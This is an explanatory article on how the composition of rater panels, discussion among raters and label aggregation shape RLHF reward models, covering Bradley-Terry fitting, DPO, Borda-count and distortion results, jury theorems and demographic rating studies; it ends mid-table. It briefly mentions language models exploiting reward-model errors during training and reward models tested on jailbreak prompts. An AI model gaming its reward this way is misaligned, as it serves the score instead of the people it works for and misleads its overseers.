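# How the choice of raters and discussion among them change reward models

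## How human ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones. Developers then pay people, called raters or annotators, to compare answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters prefer. The reward model's scores guide the rest of the language model's training.

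Those scores come from particular people working under particular conditions, so researchers have asked whether a more diverse panel of raters, or raters who discuss an item before judging it, would produce better feedback than people labelling alone. Answering that requires knowing how judgments are used to train the reward model and deciding what "better" means.

### One item, from prompt to score

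A preference label consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected one.

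Suppose five people had compared the two answers, and four chose GPT-4's while the fifth, who dislikes caveats, chose the short one. The developer must decide whether to train on all five labels, on the majority's choice, or on the share who chose each answer. Often only one person sees each pair, so the developer doesn't face this decision. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model, and had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases to save money. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

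InstructGPT is old, but developers keep most newer practice private. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting human ratings the most opaque part of modern RLHF and notes that outsiders normally never see the instructions given to raters. Many developers let raters mark how much better one answer is than another, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert says almost all of them reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

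The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. The penalty (the "loss") for each label is

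loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the reward model scores GPT-4's answer two points higher, each of the four labels in its favour adds 0.13 to the loss, and the fifth rater's label adds 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula also assumes all raters share one set of underlying scores, which is less plausible for a mixed panel.

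In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score as the language model drifts from its starting version, because the reward model is only an approximation and training for higher scores can lead the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. OpenAI's team used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step, so a rater's judgments can affect training on many answers that the rater never saw.

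### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train on preference labels without building a reward model first. For any given scoring rule, the language model that best balances a high score against the drift penalty has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Rearranging that relation gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

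score = β × log(p / p₀) + c

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The term c depends only on the prompt. Estimating c takes a lot of computation, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so c cancels. The loss then depends only on the probabilities of the two language models. Training on the PRISM item would make GPT-4's answer more likely relative to "Jacob Zuma", and the update would be larger if the model's implied scores ranked "Jacob Zuma" higher.

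Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reward is implicit in the language model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on ratings from different social groups, then measured how toxic and how emotionally aware the models' answers were. A difference between two such models is evidence that the choice of panel changed the final model, but it is weaker evidence about what a separate reward model would have learned from the same ratings.

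In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit ones relied more on the exact words of an answer. They ranked answers less accurately when the text was paraphrased or translated, but as accurately or more so when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A panel effect could therefore be larger or smaller in an explicit reward model, and a DPO experiment alone cannot show which.

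A better reward model does not guarantee a better final model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studied how raters weigh conflicting principles, such as accuracy and reassurance when a tired user asks what might be wrong with their health. It found that reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce the raters' priorities, but language models trained with RLHF did not reliably adopt them.

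### Who rates, whether they talk, and how their labels combine

Three decisions in this process are easy to confuse. Panel composition is the mix of people who rate. Deliberation format is whether and how they exchange reasons before the final label. Aggregation is the rule that turns several labels into a training signal. In the South African example, a developer could replace the five raters with five others, let the same five discuss caveats before voting, or keep their original votes and count them differently. Each change might affect the score for a different reason.

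Ali and colleagues varied the composition of the rater group and the aggregation of ratings separately. To study composition, they trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings and keeping every rating. To study aggregation, they compared five ways of handling the toxicity ratings: all ratings, the majority's rating, only the items on which everyone agreed, the first rater's rating, and a rounded average. The participants rated independently throughout, so the study did not test the effect of discussion.

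In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery, the members talk, and a vote or a negotiated text replaces the count of individual labels. If a model trained on an assembly's conclusions differs from one trained on ordinary crowd labels, any of these changes could be responsible. Adjudication, in which raters who disagreed meet to settle on a label, also introduces discussion and changes how labels are combined at the same time. InstructGPT's contractors had a shared chat room, but they used it to ask the researchers questions, which is closer to supervision than to deliberation.

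It also matters whether a panel is diverse across a whole dataset or on each item. Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany, aiming for balance on gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country. Each participant rated five of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so each pair had 3.1 raters on average. Three people are too few to represent a population, so the raters are balanced only across the dataset as a whole, and a majority vote on a single item will often depend on who happened to rate it.

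### Measuring agreement

Studies of panels usually report how much raters agree, and the most common figure in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen each judge ten items as 0 or 1. They differ on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Of their twenty judgments, fourteen are 0s and six are 1s, so two judgments drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. It is this low despite six matches in ten because most answers are 0, so raters would often match even without looking at the items. For graded scales, the calculation can give large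 gaps between ratings more weight than small ones.

Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Ratings of AI outputs tend to fall well short. Within the demographic groups that Ali and colleagues compared, alpha for toxicity ran from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so people in the same group still disagreed a great deal. The same study reports disagreement in 85% of cases, but that figure counts any difference in ratings, even between a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would be an alpha of roughly 0.45 if there were two equally common options and no ties.

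Alpha has two limits as a way to compare panels. It doesn't distinguish disagreement caused by carelessness from disagreement caused by different values. It is also meant for raters who worked independently. Raters who have just settled on a shared label through discussion will agree, so the rise in alpha is weak evidence that the label improved.

### What the ratings are for

Whether low agreement is a problem depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that the technical literature tends to blur. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority on behalf of a public, in which case their judgment gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not it matches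 some independent truth. Each role has its own standard for judging the ratings, and Coyne works out what each role implies for how the rating process should be designed.

| Role | Yardstick | Whom to recruit | Should raters agree? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Fidelity to the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | A single verdict usually suffices |
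| Evidence about facts | Accuracy | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | Accuracy about the spread of those views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Not necessarily | Keep the shares |
| Authority | Legitimacy | A random, representative group | Not necessarily | Unsettled; majority rule is a starting point |

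The value of a diverse panel depends on the raters' role. Under extension, diversity has no value of its own, and Coyne calls worries about representation "simply misplaced" because one would expect the best raters to resemble the designers. Designers who want to follow the community's standards are an exception and should recruit raters accordingly. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", and they screened applicants partly on agreement with the research team. They also looked for people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which fits the evidence role better. Coyne considers this combination a minor case of a process working against itself.

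When ratings are used as evidence about facts, the classic argument for more raters is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The argument for diverse raters is that some harms are visible mainly to the people who would suffer them, so a panel needs a wide range of members but doesn't have to match the population's proportions.

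Proportions matter when the target is what a community thinks, and the developer then has to say which community. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate what a model should do with disagreement from whose preferences define success. They give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. A panel study that reports only overall accuracy could miss this kind of error.

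The requirements for a panel are strictest when it is meant to have authority. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no standing to decide for others, but that a randomly chosen, representative group may have some, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer has also agreed to be bound by it. Critics could object that raters work for the developer and so cannot have power over it. Coyne answers that governments routinely set up independent agencies with authority over the bodies that created them. This answer seems right in principle, but agreeing to be bound is a demanding condition. A developer that surveys a representative sample and then discards the labels it dislikes has learned something about public opinion but has handed over no authority. Tests of the finished model cannot establish legitimacy either, because a binding public process and a lucky guess by the designers could produce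 identical scores.

The roles of evidence and authority can coexist. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random from the public. In Coyne's view, authority is incompatible with extension, because selecting or correcting raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Even letting raters discuss hard cases with researchers can dilute the raters' own judgment.

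The roles also affect how to interpret a low alpha. InstructGPT's instructions called for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't specify whose standards to use. One contractor might apply company policy, another a personal view, and a third a guess at public opinion. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement common in the field, though no experiment in the paper tests the idea. If it is correct, some apparent disagreement about values comes from people answering different questions, and clearer instructions would remove it without changing the panel.

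Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each task. In the South African example, who holds the office is a question of fact, so it needs raters who know the answer. Whether to add a caveat is closer to a question of style, which Coyne would largely leave to the designers. Coyne treats whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer as a matter for authority, even though the election had a winner, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. An ordinary preference label covers all such considerations with one choice, and Lambert notes that the reward model then compresses them into one number. Coyne would have developers run separate processes, each with its own raters and instructions, but concedes that someone must still decide how much each counts when they conflict.

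## What theory predicts when raters differ and when they talk

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when raters disagree. The score then depends mostly on how many raters take each side, and much less on how strongly they feel.

### The score learned from a mixed panel

Suppose that two groups of raters compare the same two responses. Group A makes up 70% of the panel and prefers response 1 by 1 unit of reward. Group B makes up the other 30% and prefers response 2 by 3 units. If people in each group choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of group A will pick response 1, but only 5% of group B will. The share of all labels that favour response 1 is

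P = 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

The developer pools the labels and trains one reward model on them. If the model scores response 1 higher by d points, the average loss per label is

loss = −P × log σ(d) − (1 − P) × log(1 − σ(d))

Here σ(d) is short for 1 / (1 + e^−d), the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers response 1. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − P, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals P. Solving for d gives

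d = log(P / (1 − P))

When response 1 wins 52.6% of comparisons, d is about +0.10, so the reward model ranks it first. But the raters' average difference in reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours response 2.

The two results differ because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 1 unit produces a 73% majority within a group, and a preference of 3 units produces a 95% majority. Group B cares three times as much as group A, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split.

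Changing the panel's composition changes the score even if nobody changes their mind:

| Group A's share of the panel | Labels favouring response 1 | Learned difference | Average difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59.4% | +0.38 | +0.2 |
| 70% | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 38.9% | −0.45 | −1.0 |

The reward model ranks response 1 higher whenever group A makes up more than about 66% of the panel, but response 1 has the higher average only when that share is above 75%. Between those two shares, the model ranks the responses in the opposite order from their averages.

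A panel with equal numbers from each group does not always fix the problem. If the users are split 70/30, an equal panel happens to give the right ranking here, because the extra weight on group B makes up for the lost strength of its members' preference. But if group B preferred response 2 by only 1.2 units, the users' average would favour response 1 by 0.34, while an equal panel would lead the reward model to favour response 2.

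The derivation considers only one pair of responses. A real reward model fits many pairs with the same parameters, so it only approximates these values. The retraining experiments described later test how much the mix of raters changes real models.

### More than two answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks several possible answers to a prompt by their Borda count, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. In elections, the Borda rule similarly gives a candidate points for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

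Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but does great harm to the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the differences among raters act like the same kind of random noise for every answer. The two rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as it is with the Pell Grant. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about a panel's composition for prompts where disagreement is concentrated in this way.

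The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters happened to see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three responses and two equally common types of user:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

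Response 2 has the highest average. DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses that order if response 3 makes up 4%. Users' opinions are the same in both cases, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

Pooling can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but narrowly win the Borda count. They found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The second-least enthusiastic of the four answers won the Borda count, but the least enthusiastic had the highest estimated average reward.

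A voter who understands the Borda count can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival below options the voter thinks are worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters of AI outputs have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

### How much a single ranking can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly the trained model can serve users. They use a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the highest average utility that any model could give users divided by the average utility that the trained model gives them, in the worst case. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case another model would give users twice as much utility on average.

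The proof relies on a small minority that cares a lot and a large majority that barely cares. Suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Suppose also that β, which measures how reliably people choose what they value more, is 5. The minority then picks the special response over any other 99% of the time, and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Together they pick it 50% of the time, so every comparison is a tie. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the pooled labels show no difference between them.

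If each person supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. This limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. Standard RLHF does worse than the limit. Without a drift penalty its worst case is at least about β when β is large, and with a limit on drift it can grow exponentially in β. The worst cases arise when most of the comparisons involve a response that the drift limit then puts out of reach. The reward model fits those comparisons well and misjudges the responses that the language model can actually give. A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to do well in pairwise votes against any alternative model, and it achieves the best possible guarantee.

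These results are worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how much a typical chatbot's users lose. They also assume that one person's unit of utility is comparable with another's. The Bradley-Terry formula treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so a rater who always picks the shorter answer out of habit appears to care deeply about length. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if a small group holds extreme ones. Average utility is a reasonable benchmark, but a reward model that falls short of it has not always failed.

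Since the information is missing from the labels, a cleverer way of fitting them cannot restore it in general. Developers would have to collect something more:

- **Longer rankings.** According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices cannot reveal what hidden types of rater a dataset contains, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.
- **Linked labels.** Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which two comparisons came from the same person is enough for a partial correction to DPO.
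- **Response times.** *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time that a rater takes to choose, drawing on a psychological model that links choices and their speed.
- **Group membership.** Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use it to train a model that can give different groups different answers. Each group then gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

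Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Their method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test was small and its subject easy, and the method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. But the result suggests that a diverse panel is more useful if the developer records who gave each label.

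### What majority voting does to a split

Suppose that 70% of people would choose response 1. If a developer asks three of them and keeps only the majority's choice, response 1 wins with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

With five raters, response 1 wins the majority vote 83.7% of the time. The learned difference in score between the two responses rises from 0.85 with individual labels to 1.29 with majorities of three and 1.64 with majorities of five, although public opinion stays the same. With a drift penalty of strength 1, the odds of response 1 over response 2 are multiplied by 2.3 after training on individual labels and by 5.1 after training on five-person majorities.

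Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied this exaggeration mathematically. In their model, majority voting inflates the learned scale roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labellers, while training on every label recovers the right scale and uses the data more efficiently. They also found that majority voting is more robust when the assumed formula for people's choices is wrong. However, they assume that all labellers apply the same underlying standard with some noise, so their results don't cover a panel whose members want different things.

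The alternative is to keep the share of raters on each side. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the share among m randomly drawn raters is an unbiased estimate of the population's share, with variance p(1 − p)/m. For a 70% split and five raters, the typical error is about 20 percentage points. The share for a single item is therefore a very rough estimate, but such errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset.

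Neither method solves the problem of the passionate minority. In the first example, 52.6% of labels favoured response 1, and majority voting among three random raters would raise that to 53.9%.

### When more raters mean more accuracy

If the question has a correct answer, sharpening the split is exactly what the developer wants. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 83.7% of the time, and eleven do so 92.2% of the time. This is the effect behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Its full assumptions are:

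- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Each person is right with the same probability, which is above one half.
- Whether one person is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

Under these conditions, the majority's reliability rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each person is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

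Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Raters who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same instructions, rely on the same websites and find the same fluent falsehoods convincing. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence undermines Condorcet's conclusion in courtrooms and in many expert panels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) covers later theorems with a more believable limit, in which a very large group can be no more reliable than its evidence. If the evidence misleads people on 10% of items, even a panel of thousands will get about 10% of the items wrong.

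A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra raters. Suppose that n raters each estimate an answer's quality, that their errors have the same variance, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of one rater. A panel of independent raters would match it with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. For 12 raters with a correlation of 0.3, this effective number is about 2.8, and it can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many raters the developer adds. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes an analysis of this kind by Clemen and Winkler, and concludes that in many cases it does not pay to consult many experts. The formula is for averages of numerical ratings, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

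This gives a purely statistical argument for diversity. If the 12 raters are split into two groups of six, with errors that have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, each group counts as 2.4 independent raters, for a total of 4.8 instead of 2.8. The benefit depends on whether the groups make different mistakes, and a panel balanced by age and gender can still consist of people who all trust the same wrong source.

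Diversity can also reduce accuracy if it brings in people who know less. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two novices are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time when they judge independently, so the expert would do better alone.

### The claim that diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in a 2004 theorem, often summarised as "diversity beats ability". It concerns people who agree on how good each solution is and take turns improving one until nobody can improve it further. No individual can reach the best solution from every starting point, but someone in the population can improve any solution that falls short of the best. Hong and Page concluded that, with a large enough pool of candidates, a randomly chosen group can outperform a same-sized group of the best individuals.

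The theorem's result depends on how the group of top performers is chosen. The pool contains many copies of each type of person, so if the pool is large enough, the top performers are all copies of the single best type. They all get stuck in the same places, so a group of them does no better than one. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little real content for reasons of this kind.

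Despite the criticism, it can be worth trading some ability for raters who overlap less. In fact-checking, for example, if three raters all spot the same six of an answer's ten errors, they find only six together. Three weaker raters who spot four each might find all ten if they look for different things. But a developer would normally compare a diverse panel with several strong raters who differ somewhat from one another, and the theorem doesn't show which of those panels would do better.

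The theorem also assumes that all problem-solvers share one measure of quality, so it excludes disagreement about what counts as good, the kind that matters most for reward modelling. It offers some support for using diverse raters to find factual errors or security flaws, but none for the idea that a diverse panel will find the "right" balance between brevity and caution.

### What changes when raters talk

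Discussion breaks the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The theorem gives conditions under which groups of raters who judge independently do well, but it doesn't imply that groups who talk do worse. The effect of discussion depends on whether raters pool information, settle on shared criteria, or simply conform.

**Pooling information raises accuracy when people can recognise the truth once they hear it.** In the question about South Africa's president, suppose that only 20% of potential raters know that Jacob Zuma has left office, and everyone else picks the short, confident answer. Five raters who vote without discussion will choose the correct answer only 6% of the time, and a bigger panel would do worse. If a rater who knows the truth can prove it to the others, the panel will choose correctly whenever it has at least one such rater, which happens 67% of the time.

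Diversity makes discussion more useful. People who already know the same things have little to gain from talking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes. The entry tentatively concludes that discussion usually improves individual judgment. Hedden's *Should Juries Deliberate?* is more pessimistic and argues that juries should not reach verdicts through free, unstructured discussion. He considers alternatives that include voting without discussion and the Delphi method, a tightly structured form of deliberation. He cites a study of mock juries in which discussion improved jurors' memory of the trial only slightly and increased their confidence whether or not they were right.

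Discussion improves a panel's majority vote only if it raises individual accuracy enough to make up for the lost independence. Five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach 83.7% accuracy by majority vote. If discussion leaves them all with the same opinion, the panel is only as accurate as any one of them, so each would have to end up above 83.7% for discussion to help. That is plausible when someone can look up a fact and show it to the others, but much less so when the raters are judging from a vague impression of quality.

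**Settling on shared criteria raises agreement, but it raises accuracy only if the criteria are the right ones.** Hedden notes that jurors may need to talk to agree on what the standard of proof means. Raters may likewise need to agree on whether a "helpful" answer should include warnings. Their labels become more consistent whichever meaning they settle on, but more accurate only if it is the one the developer intended.

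Mixed criteria measurably affect reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, the model trained only on harmlessness ratings in 4%, and the model trained on both in 25%. These raters had different instructions, so the developer could have kept their labels apart. But when raters adopt different criteria without saying so, discussion may be the easiest way to find out.

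Discussion could also restore some of the information that pairwise labels lose. In the example with groups A and B, members of group B could explain why response 2 matters so much to them, and members of group A, who care only slightly, might agree to choose it. The label would then favour the response with the higher average reward. This outcome is not guaranteed, because a skilled speaker can exaggerate, but raters who don't talk to each other could reach it only by luck.

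**Conformity raises agreement without adding information.** If five raters score an answer with independent errors, and four then move halfway towards the first speaker's score, every gap between two raters halves and the panel looks much more reliable. But the first speaker's error now makes up most of the error in the average, so the average is only as precise as that of 2.5 independent raters.

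People can conform without being timid. Hedden describes an experiment in which people guessed which of two urns the experimenter was using, one with two red balls and one white, the other with two white and one red. Each person drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess. If the first two people guess the mostly red urn, a third who draws white should still agree with them, since two earlier draws outweigh one, and so should everyone after that, whatever they draw. The first two draws will both be misleading one time in nine, and the whole group will then be wrong even though everyone reasoned correctly.

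Social pressure can also suppress disagreement when raters talk. Hedden cites a survey of about 3,500 jurors by Waters and Hans, in which 38% of juries had at least one member who would privately have reached a different overall verdict, though some of these jurors may have agreed just to end deliberations. He also cites evidence that lower-status members of groups speak less and have less influence, so a developer who recruits raters for their different perspectives might lose those perspectives in the discussion. Small-group experiments have found that discussion can even leave groups more extreme than their members were at the start, a tendency known as group polarisation.

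When raters in the minority go along with the majority, the effect on the reward model is the same as that of majority voting. If 70% of people favour response 1 and the minority on each panel of five gives in, 83.7% of the final labels will favour response 1. Keeping every label would no longer preserve the 70–30 split, because the minority would already have changed their labels. To detect this, a developer needs a label from each rater both before and after the discussion. Making the last vote private would reduce the social pressure, but it would not undo a cascade like the one with the urns, because the raters would already have heard one another's opinions.

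## How much rater disagreement depends on who the raters are

The choice of raters can change a reward model only if people judge the same answers differently. They do, but demographic traits account for a small part of the difference. More of it seems to come from individual outlook, and some comes from the same person rating nearly identical items differently. Most of the evidence comes from harmfulness ratings, which limits how far it applies to preference labels.

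### Differences between groups

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any of them made the rater's overall rating "unsafe". About a third of the overall ratings were "unsafe".

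Under this rule, occasional mistakes can create disagreement. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. They also found that the crowd's majority label differed from the safety experts' label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", so replacing the experts with a diverse crowd would have made the labels more permissive.

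*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the whole dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. Its Bayesian multilevel model gives each rater and each conversation a baseline, then estimates the effects of race, gender, age and education. Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but they did in combination. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to rate one safe. The model also estimated a strong effect of age, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction.

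The model's predictors explained 28% of the variance in ratings, or 30% when the effect of race could vary with the other traits. These figures overstate the role of demographics because the predictors also include the phase of data collection, which made the largest difference. The last phase used more harmful conversations.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited a panel to study combinations of demographic traits. Their dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters in 30 groups, formed from two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale of harm. Overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24. The team favoured images that trained safety raters had disagreed about, so its raters probably disagreed more than they would about ordinary images.

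To compare groups, the researchers used rank tests that adjusted for the raters' other traits and the image's topic. They report the chance that a random member of one group gives a higher harm rating than a random member of another, where 0.5 means no difference:

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black rater higher than White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Woman higher than man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
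| Gen Z (18–27) higher than Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a chance of 0.57 would mean that the groups' averages differed by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the groups were also the same size, that difference would explain about 1.5% of the variance in ratings.

Black Gen Z raters agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, and the ratio was 1.30 for Black Millennials. Of the 31 groups defined by two traits, only these two showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for multiple tests.

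Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small panels that developers normally use. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the first panel would usually flag as unsafe and the second would pass. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, the count was 24 to 28 of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, or about 6% for each group. A developer who cares about those images has a good reason to recruit such raters, but for most images the choice of group didn't reliably change the verdict.

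### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Every gap in the table is narrower when raters judge harm to others. The Black–White gap shrinks by more than half, measured in standard deviations. One plausible reason is that raters predicting others' reactions are all trying to estimate how the same public would react, whereas their own reactions depend on their different experiences.

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons behind these ratings. It uses the same 637 raters and images, so it helps explain the DIVE results but doesn't independently confirm them. Raters generally thought an image would harm others more than it harmed them, and the size of this gap varied between groups. Many of the 5,372 written comments were about other people's likely reactions. On a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, one rater warned that without an explanation people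 would see bloodstains. Other raters objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match the prompt.

A third of the panel wrote no comments, so the comments overrepresent talkative raters. But they show that some apparent disagreement about harm is about image quality, or about whose reaction to report. A developer who recruits a diverse panel for its members' own reactions has to ask for those reactions, or the instructions may keep much of the panel's diversity out of the ratings.

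### How much traits explain

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured far more about each rater in *PLURIHARMS*. They chose 150 mostly borderline prompts and asked 100 people in the United States to rate their harmfulness from 0 to 100. They recorded ten demographic and background traits, including politics, education and experience of online toxicity, and condensed 21 psychological measures into three factors. They then tested these ten traits and three factors in a regression with a separate baseline for each prompt.

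Ten of the 13 were significant. Raters who had seen more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Yet all the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance:

| Predictors | Variance explained | Reduction in typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% | 3.5% |
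| Features of the prompt | 27.3% | 14.7% |

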